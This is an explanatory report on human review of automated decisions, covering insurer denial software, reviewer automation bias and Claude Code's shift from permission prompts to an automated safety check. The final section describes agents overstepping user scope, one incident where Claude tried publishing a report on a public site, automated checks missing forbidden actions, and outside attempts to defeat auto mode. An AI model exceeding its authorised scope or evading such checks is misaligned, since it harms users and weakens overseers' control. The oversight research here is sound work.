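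In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company evaluated staff and what its internal AI review board did. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the source code or underlying data. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and schedules the case to be ready for trial in December 2027.

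### Why winning appeals reveals little about the error rate

The plaintiffs also allege that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. This seems to be a claim about appeals. Zachary (2026), in *[ICYMI] Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*, says the allegation is that more than 90% of denials were reversed when appealed. Even if that is true, the error rate across all denials would still be largely unknown.

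Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, and patients appeal 200 of them and win 180, a reversal rate of 90%. If every appeal was decided correctly, the insurer knows that 180 denials were wrong and 20 were right, but it has learned nothing directly about the other 99,800.

| Assumption about the 99,800 denials nobody appealed | Total wrong denials | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| All were right | 180 | 0.18% |
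| Half were wrong | 50,080 | 50.08% |
| 90% were wrong, as among the appeals | 90,000 | 90% |
| All were wrong | 99,980 | 99.98% |

The third row is correct only if the people who appeal resemble those who don't, and they probably don't. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, a large bill or a doctor willing to write a letter, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But plenty of people with strong cases give up because they are ill, or because paying US$350 is easier than arguing about it. Appeals can also go wrong, as van Terheyden's first one did. (Online platforms that remove users' posts face the same problem when they interpret appeals.)

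The range for the possible share of wrong denials narrows when more people appeal. According to figures that a congressional committee chair cited in 2023 and ProPublica reported, patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five denials of prior authorisation (an insurer's approval before treatment) and won about 80% of those appeals. So between about 16% and 96% of the denials were wrong.

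Medicare Advantage insurers together denied about 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, according to the research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed about 11.5% of the denials, and about 81% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The share of all denials that were wrong therefore lies between 9%, if every denial that went unappealed was right, and 98%, if every one was wrong. Appeals are rarer in plans bought through the federal insurance marketplace. KFF found that people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims there in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered.

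A random sample of denials can provide an estimate of how often they are wrong, which appeals can't. In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a review of randomly chosen denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued during one week in June 2019. Its reviewers found that 13% of the refused prior authorisation requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is still a lot of wrongly refused care, but it is far below 80% or 90%. The sample is old and provides little evidence about any particular insurer or tool, but it suggests that the plaintiffs' figure, if it describes appeals, could greatly overstate how often the denials were wrong.

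### Rules that require a clinician

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified professional must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software can't rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators can inspect it.

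SB 1120 requires reviewers to consider each patient's medical history. Nobody can do that for 50 patients in ten seconds, so the law appears to rule out the kind of bulk denial that ProPublica described. But California already required a thorough and fair investigation of claims when Cigna was using PxDx. SB 1120 sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload, and it doesn't make insurers publish the share of denials that were wrong. Its effect on the quality of review probably depends on whether regulators ask for records like Cigna's monthly scorecards, which listed how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled.

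The federal rules for Medicare Advantage are similar. Since 2024, insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient, and a doctor or other professional with suitable expertise must review a denial. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that they could use software to predict how long a patient might stay in a facility, but couldn't end coverage based on the prediction alone. This rules out the most serious practice that UnitedHealth's critics allege, which is ending coverage solely because of a prediction. The rule is harder to enforce when the prediction prompts a review and a busy doctor finds a reason to agree with it. In 2026, insurers also had to start publishing yearly figures on approvals, denials and successful appeals. These figures will help with comparisons but can't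 reveal errors that nobody appealed.

### WISeR: paying reviewers from the savings

In January 2026, CMS began a pilot requiring advance approval for some services in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required it. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, covers 41 types of service in six states, including steroid injections for back pain. Private technology companies review the requests and can use AI. CMS says a licensed clinician must review every refusal.

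Unlike the other two sets of rules, WISeR ties a company's pay to the quality of its decisions. CMS can reduce or withhold pay for poor performance, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But the company also earns a share of the savings, calculated from requests that "did not result in a paid claim", according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

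Patients can't appeal a refusal until the doctor has performed the procedure and submitted a claim, at the risk that Medicare won't pay (DLA Piper, 2026). If the patient gives up, there is no claim and no appeal, and the refused request can count as a saving. According to the National Law Review, doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company pays for each new review. That gives the company some reason to get the answer right the first time, but the penalty for a wrong refusal still depends heavily on someone persisting.

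Researchers at Brown and the University of Minnesota compared the six states with the rest of the country over the pilot's first six months. Patients in those states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other services studied, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The lead author, Hannah Neprash, said the researchers couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some doctors may also have stopped requesting approval, and an audit of denials would miss those cases.

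CMS's own letters, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, describe more basic failures. In February 2026, the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to answer within three. In March, CMS warned the Washington contractor about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says the records the foundation released in September include reports of patient harm. Hanson is more cautious about the letters, which don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. A Senate attempt to repeal the pilot failed in July 2026, but Congress could still cut off its funding.

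### Automating approvals but never denials

Insurers needn't go back to reviewing every request by hand. Waiting for approval can harm patients, and a person adds little when a request plainly meets the rules. WISeR was meant to answer most requests within 72 hours, which one specialist quoted by HFMA, an association for healthcare finance managers, called unprecedented for prior authorisation. But hospitals in Washington reported waiting four to eight weeks for approval of procedures that they used to complete in about two. The companies blamed a rushed start, so automation itself may not be slow, but the delays show that software alone doesn't guarantee quick approval.

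An insurer can get much of the speed of automation by letting software approve requests but never deny them. If the software immediately approves 80,000 of 100,000 requests, reviewers can spend their time on the remaining 20,000. The software will sometimes approve care that it shouldn't, which can expose a patient to unnecessary treatment. But the insurer pays for that mistake, so it has a motive to look for it, and it has the records to do so. A wrong denial saves the insurer money, and the patient has to object to get it corrected.

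WISeR's rules permit this arrangement because they require a clinician only for refusals. Health insurers also promised in 2025 to issue at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time by 2027, while keeping medical professionals in charge of clinical refusals.

Cigna describes PxDx as a way to pay routine claims faster, which would fit the same design if a doctor properly reviewed every claim that failed to match. For small claims, though, that review could cost more than the test, so Cigna would probably go back to paying many of them without review, including some for unneeded tests. That may be acceptable for claims of a few hundred dollars, but less so for expensive treatment or where fraud is common.

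Approve-only automation also leaves the hardest cases to reviewers who know that the software did not approve them. They could easily start to read each referral as a recommendation to deny.

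## Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI: can reviewers notice errors?

Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial, so their record can't show what reviewers would catch with time to look. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to check an AI's answers while the researchers made the AI steadily worse. Participants could listen to the evidence as often as they liked.

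### How the experiment worked

Each participant listened to 40 heartbeat recordings, in four blocks of ten, and classified each as normal or abnormal. Half of the recordings in every block were abnormal. Participants also received a recommendation, "normal" or "abnormal", which the researchers said came from an AI system with 96% accuracy. In fact the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand, so that nine out of ten were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

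The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups of 24. One group saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording. The other group had to give their own answer and rate their confidence in it before seeing the AI's, and could then revise their answer. This second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think a case through before a machine's answer can influence them. It also let the researchers measure how well people did without help.

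Averaged over both groups, the physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. Their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly, so the recordings weren't getting harder, and tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

The AI was wrong every time in the last block and only two answers were possible, so anyone who disagreed with it was right. A participant who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one. The catch rate in that block, meaning the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer stops, was therefore 58.33%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

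Schlicker and colleagues had expected cognitive forcing to help, but it made no significant difference over the whole experiment. In the last block, the group that answered before seeing the AI's answer scored 52.08%, against 64.58% for the group that saw it straight away. With 24 people in each group and only ten recordings in the block, this is too little data to conclude that cognitive forcing does harm.

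### Catching errors without noticing the fault

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. The rest reported no change, although the system had just given them ten wrong answers in a row, with mismatched pictures.

Catching individual errors is a different skill from noticing that the system is faulty. In the last block, participants rejected more than half of the wrong answers, yet few concluded that the system had broken. A doctor who only corrects answers protects one patient at a time and misses the chance to get the system switched off by reporting the fault.

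Some arithmetic helps explain why the fault was hard to see. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly without help and believes that the AI gets 96% right. If the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the two will disagree on 27 recordings out of 100, and the AI will be right about 24 of those. A doctor who believes the 96% figure should defer to the AI in eight disagreements out of nine.

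If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, the doctor and the AI will disagree on 45 recordings out of 100, and the doctor will be right on 30 of those. Deferring to the AI has become a mistake, but in a block of ten recordings the doctor would see only four or five disagreements, up from about three. The doctor could easily attribute the increase to chance or to a poor ear.

The participants' ratings fit this explanation. In the group that answered first, confidence in their own unaided answers had dropped significantly by the third block, although those answers were as good as before. Their trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI.

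The sample was also fairly junior. Eighteen participants (37.5%) were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors still working under supervision, and only 11 were experienced. The results did not differ by experience, but 11 experienced doctors are too few to settle whether it matters. The participants worked in a quiet room with no patient to examine and little other clinical information. The AI's decline was fast and always came in the same order, so the researchers can't rule out an effect of the order. They also can't tell whether the wrong answers or the mismatched pictures contributed more to the result in the last block. They expect oversight to be harder in a clinic, where faults may be subtler and doctors are tired and short of time.

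### Two standards for successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose two ways to define success. One requires the human and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, which tests whether the reviewer is worth having. The other requires them to do no worse than the human alone, which tests whether the AI is worth having.

| Block | AI alone | Human with AI | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than the unaided human? |
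|---|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.45% | No | Apparently yes |
| 2 | 60% | Above 60% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 50% | Above 50% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0% | 58.33% | Yes | No |

The paper names only the last three blocks as failures on the second standard, which suggests that participants met it before then. They did not meet both standards in any block. They would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation when the AI worked well and by ignoring it when it worked badly. The first standard means little in the fourth block because the AI was always wrong there, so a single right answer was enough to beat it.

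An organisation that would otherwise let the AI decide alone should use the first standard, and one that would otherwise leave the work to people should use the second. A software company that advertises "doctors do better with our product" has met only the second. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits from combining people and AI, but that the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently. Some of the apparent disagreement in this field may come from researchers using different standards.

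The second standard could also become easier to meet because people lose skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (José Daniel Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted an AI tool and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a simple before-and-after comparison over six months, so something other than the AI tool may have caused the drop.

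### Following wrong advice

An earlier experiment found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the very experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

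Experience clearly helped, yet even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Part of each gap probably exists because correct suggestions helped, so it overstates the harm from the wrong ones. The AI's error rate was also far higher than in systems that hospitals use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can mislead radiologists, but a poor guide to how often this happens at work.

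An AI can also mislead by failing to flag something. Taib and colleagues (2026) had ten British breast-screening readers examine 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The drop is easier to interpret because this study compared aided with unaided reading, but ten readers is a very small sample.

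Training may not be enough to prevent this. Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received a language model's suggestions, with serious errors planted in three of the six cases, and reasoned less accurately than the group that received the unaltered suggestions. The study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course reduced the problem, but it didn't remove it.

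### Overriding correct advice

A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would have a perfect catch rate but would not help separate correct recommendations from wrong ones. Assessing reviewers therefore requires both the catch rate and the wrongful reversal rate, which is the share of correct decisions that a reviewer changes into wrong ones.

The first block of the heart-sound experiment gives a rough idea of how often participants rejected correct AI answers. Participants got about 1.9 of ten recordings wrong on average, and the AI's single error can explain at most one of those mistakes. They therefore rejected at least 0.9 of the AI's nine correct answers on average, or about 10%. If everyone caught the AI's error, they rejected about 21%.

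Even a modest wrongful reversal rate does a lot of damage when the AI is good. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of wrong decisions and wrongly reverse 5% of correct ones. If the AI makes 20 errors in 100 decisions, they fix 12 and introduce 4. If the AI makes only 2 errors, they fix about 1 and introduce about 5. The break-even point is roughly 8 errors in 100, and below that the organisation would get fewer errors without the reviewers. (Permission prompts in Claude Code, an AI tool for programmers, raise the same question outside medicine.)

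Experts seem to have particular trouble here. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* examined how doctors used AI to diagnose Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, doctors disregarded a correct suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis, while in 8% a correct suggestion led them to fix a wrong one. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI had agreed with it, and less likely to let the AI correct them.

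Physicians can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez describes, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression or asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't test either explanation. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the performance gap between a model and the people checking it could be greater today.

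Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. Drawing on results like these, they argue that once an AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having physicians correct it will probably make care worse. They blame deskilling and algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three quarters of the studies on algorithm aversion found it, and it was strongest among highly trained experts.

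Two of the four authors have financial interests in AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a medical AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The authors concede that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. According to epocrates, they make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

Their argument has broader support, though. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. People generally did better with AI than without it. When the AI alone was better than the person alone, adding the person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation, but when the person alone was better, the combination beat both by nearly as much.

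Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to leave the task to the AI. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

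A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues reached a similar result. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises the review as finding that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but Medical Economics reports that clinicians and AI together did no better than the AI alone.

The heart-sound experiment doesn't quite fit this pattern. In its last three blocks, the unaided humans were better than the AI, so Vaccaro's result predicts that combining them would help. Instead, the combination did worse than the humans alone, probably because the participants didn't know they were better. The researchers had told them the AI was 96% accurate, and in the first block it nearly was. Skilled bird-watchers can cope with a mediocre AI, but people find it harder to handle a sudden decline in an AI they have learned to trust.

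### Is it automation bias or just wrong information?

Zwaan and colleagues have objected that what researchers call automation bias may simply be the effect of wrong information. People tend to do worse when a source they have reason to trust gives them a wrong answer, and a colleague or a textbook could mislead them just as well. To test whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine, researchers have to keep the wrong advice the same and change only its apparent source.

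Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. According to Sánchez, wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran a larger test with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. For about half the teachers, four answers were right, so the grade should have been 8. For the others, only one was right, so it should have been 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or an algorithm and asked each teacher what grade they would give.

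When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and 1.6 if they thought an algorithm had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

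These results largely support Zwaan's objection. Teachers were still off by 1.4 points when the grade carried a colleague's name and the right answers were marked on the page. The AI label increased the error, but only for harsh grades. The effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those most confident with technology, although the differences between these groups are uncertain.

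Goulas and colleagues think that teachers deferred to the algorithm's harsh grades because they thought it was competent. This part of the paper is less convincing, because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grade, and on average they rated the algorithm below the colleague.

The remedy depends on why reviewers miss errors. If they trust machines too much, warning them about machines might be enough. If wrong information is the main problem, they need independent evidence to check it against, such as an employer's pay records in the Robodebt cases. A second reviewer who sees only the AI's answer could be misled in the same way as the first.

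### Feedback and shared records

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis and found that a typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants found out whether each answer was right. The procedure in the heart-sound experiment didn't include this feedback either.

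Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in the experiments with feedback, and the difference was largest when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with worse results. That makes sense if explanations mainly make answers more persuasive, and people need to see outcomes to learn when to believe the AI. But Berger and colleagues compared different experiments, none of which varied only the feedback, so they call for direct tests.

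Seeing the results of treatment doesn't always help physicians notice an AI's errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a July 2026 study, physicians treated imaginary patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The drug worked equally well in both groups, but the physicians gave more doses to the "highly sensitive" patients and judged it more effective for them. Their attitude to AI made no difference. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes a second experiment in which the drug had no effect, and the physicians made the same mistake even though they could see the results. One possible reason is that someone who treats nearly every patient in a group sees few untreated recoveries to compare with.

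At work, reviewers often get no feedback at all. Cigna's doctors would have learned of a wrong denial only if the patient appealed and someone passed the result back. (Planted test cases, whose correct answers the organisation already knows, are one way to supply it.)

An organisation can also look for faults that no single reviewer could see. Under the same assumptions, a drop in the AI's accuracy from 96% to 60% gives each doctor only one or two extra disagreements in ten recordings. If 48 doctors each check ten recordings, total disagreements rise from about 130 to 216, which would be hard to miss. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to detect malfunctions.

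Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time. A 2021 study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

To count disagreements properly, a hospital needs to know what reviewers thought before they saw the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing provides this information, so it may be worth using even if it doesn't make individual reviewers more accurate. Counting only how often reviewers override the AI is less informative. Sánchez warns that a rate near zero can mean either that the AI is accurate or that nobody is checking. Answering every case twice takes time, but a hospital could ask for independent answers on a random sample of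 cases and show reviewers the AI's recommendation first on the rest.

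## Claude Code's permission prompts: human approval against an automated check

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked permission by default before most of these actions, which could mean hundreds of decisions a day. Most of the actions were harmless, such as running a test, but an occasional one could wipe a database. Programmers had to make these decisions in the middle of other work, unlike the physicians in the heart-sound experiment, whose only task was to check an AI's answers.

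On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began replacing those prompts with an automated check, called auto mode, for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Claude Code reads files and edits those in the project folder without asking. A second AI model reviews most other actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside what the user asked for. When an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job.

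If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, says that users can't change these thresholds and that approving the action Claude Code asks about restarts auto mode. After three blocks in a row, the user has to work out whether the agent keeps attempting something harmful or the check is blocking ordinary work because it lacks information about the user's systems. If nobody is available to ask during an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude carries on.

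Auto mode has since become the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps the following week, on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

The old prompts put a human in the loop. In auto mode, a user who watches the session and can interrupt it is on the loop, but many users don't watch. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and finished three code changes. Overnight, only the automated check screened the agent's commands before they ran on the company's computers.

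### Approval fatigue

People who approve one harmless request after another gradually stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users were accepting 93% of permission prompts when the article came out in March 2026, and 97% by August.

Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off.

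Some programmers also admit to being careless with permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Carelessness is probably more common than these figures suggest, since few people like to admit to it. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of using a fast tool.

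Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness instead of preference. An agent that treats fifty quick approvals as evidence that the user is happy with a type of command could be learning from clicks the user made without thinking.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure how well users catch dangerous commands at permission prompts, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers and pay them to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also measured how many of the same commands auto mode would block.

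The testers stopped 143 (13.6%) of the dangerous commands, while the automated check stopped 937 (89%). Of these commands, the check stopped 800 that testers had approved, and testers stopped 6 that the check had allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

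Requiring both human approval and the automated check for every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is about 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone and 76 points more than human approval alone.

The testers added so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the check. They stopped about 15% of the commands that the check also stopped, but only 5% of those that it allowed. A second reviewer is most useful where the first is weak, and these reviewers were even weaker there. (This also matters when an organisation decides whom to escalate difficult cases to.)

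The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the most natural explanation, but it may not explain the whole drop, because testers whose sessions ran that long may have differed from the rest, for example by clicking faster throughout.

The 13.6% figure may be too low for real work. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and a programmer may look harder at a command that could delete a month of her own work. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it stands to gain if customers let agents run for longer. But the result reflects badly on the prompts that Anthropic had relied on until then.

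Human reviewers did much better in an independent experiment than in Anthropic's study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a US$25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, and also refused about 6% of the actions the task required. However, they faced only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and an unwanted purchase is easier to recognise than a destructive command. Even under these conditions, they let through about two in five of the actions the user hadn't asked for.

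Anthropic's experiment used only dangerous commands, so it couldn't measure how often the check blocks safe ones. According to the March article, an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. A wrong block does little harm, because Claude usually finds another way. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

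Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. An AI model graded how severe the harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

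This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Auto mode was still optional, and users who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Some of the harm in "manual" sessions may also have come from commands that nobody approved individually, because users who had written broad allow rules would not have seen some of the commands those rules covered. Auto mode sets the broadest rules aside. The grading model could also have made mistakes, particularly about what a user had meant to authorise.

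The most important limitation is that the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how much harm occurred across all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. At the published rates of 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions would be harmful, so auto mode would have slightly more harmful sessions overall. These session counts are invented, but they are compatible with the published percentages.

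Outside firms also tried to defeat auto mode on purpose, and Anthropic used some of their findings to strengthen it.

### Is the machine the better judge?

These results seem to support leaving plainly dangerous commands to the automated check, which judges them better than someone who has already clicked through fifty prompts. The argument for leaving the job to it is less convincing when a command is harmless in itself and wrong only because of what the user wanted.

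Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated checks in three coding agents with deliberately vague requests. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say that it may delete only her own. Claude Code's check blocked 11 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope (46%) and 19 of the 52 within it (37%), a difference that could be due to chance.

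The check mostly lacked the information it needed. Across the three products, 132 of 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers stated the rule in the request and submitted the same actions again, Claude Code's check missed 8% of forbidden actions, down from 67%, and its wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%. The 67% comes from a repeat run on the vague requests, because the check doesn't always give the same answer. Using a more capable model didn't make up for the missing information. In the other two products, it missed as many forbidden actions as before or slightly more. In Claude Code, it missed fewer only because it often refused to answer, which counts as a block.

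The numbers are small, and the researchers took the added rules from the benchmark's answer key, so real users would write less complete rules. Still, the user is often the only one who knows whose files the agent may delete, and she can tell the agent before it starts work.

### Reviewing plans instead of steps

The other reading is that approving single steps is the wrong use of human judgement. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), by the company Unless, argues that both catch rates in Anthropic's experiment are poor because the tester and the check each judged a step without its context. Unless sells AI agents with limits set in advance, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but independent evidence supports part of it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, notes that most prompts in real products show only a raw one-line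 command, which gives the reviewer very little information.

Sometimes a person can't see the problem from the step they are asked to approve. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so a careful person would probably approve.

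Hossain and colleagues gave 80 participants requests like this in different formats. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They approved 24.2% when the screen repeated the user's original instruction and stated the combined effect of the steps, and 32.5% when it showed the instruction with a plain log of the earlier steps. The difference between those two formats could be due to chance, so most of the improvement seems to come from giving people the background in either form. But the median decision took 33 seconds when the screen stated the combined effect, compared with 16 seconds for the conventional prompt. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts a day would take nearly an hour.

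A user who reviews a plan makes one longer decision instead of many short ones. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project, proposes what it will do, and normally edits nothing until the user agrees. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts.

The contrast suggests that people do read plans. But they often reject a plan just to ask for a different approach, so we can't conclude that they catch 39% of the dangerous ones. A fair test would be to plant a serious fault in a plan, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in prompts, and count how many people find it.

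Even a good reviewer of plans can't foresee everything the agent will do. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the publication and asked the user what to do next. A plan to "upload the report" would have looked fine, so the individual steps still need to be checked. An automated check is better suited to this than a person because it doesn't get tired. Claude Code now lets a user approve a plan and then have auto mode supervise the work.

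Setting limits in advance is another way to use human judgement early, but it can fail too. A third group in Yan's experiment wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the prompts came, they approved 67% of the actions that exceeded the task, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of those actions. Yan added some people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. But the "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered.

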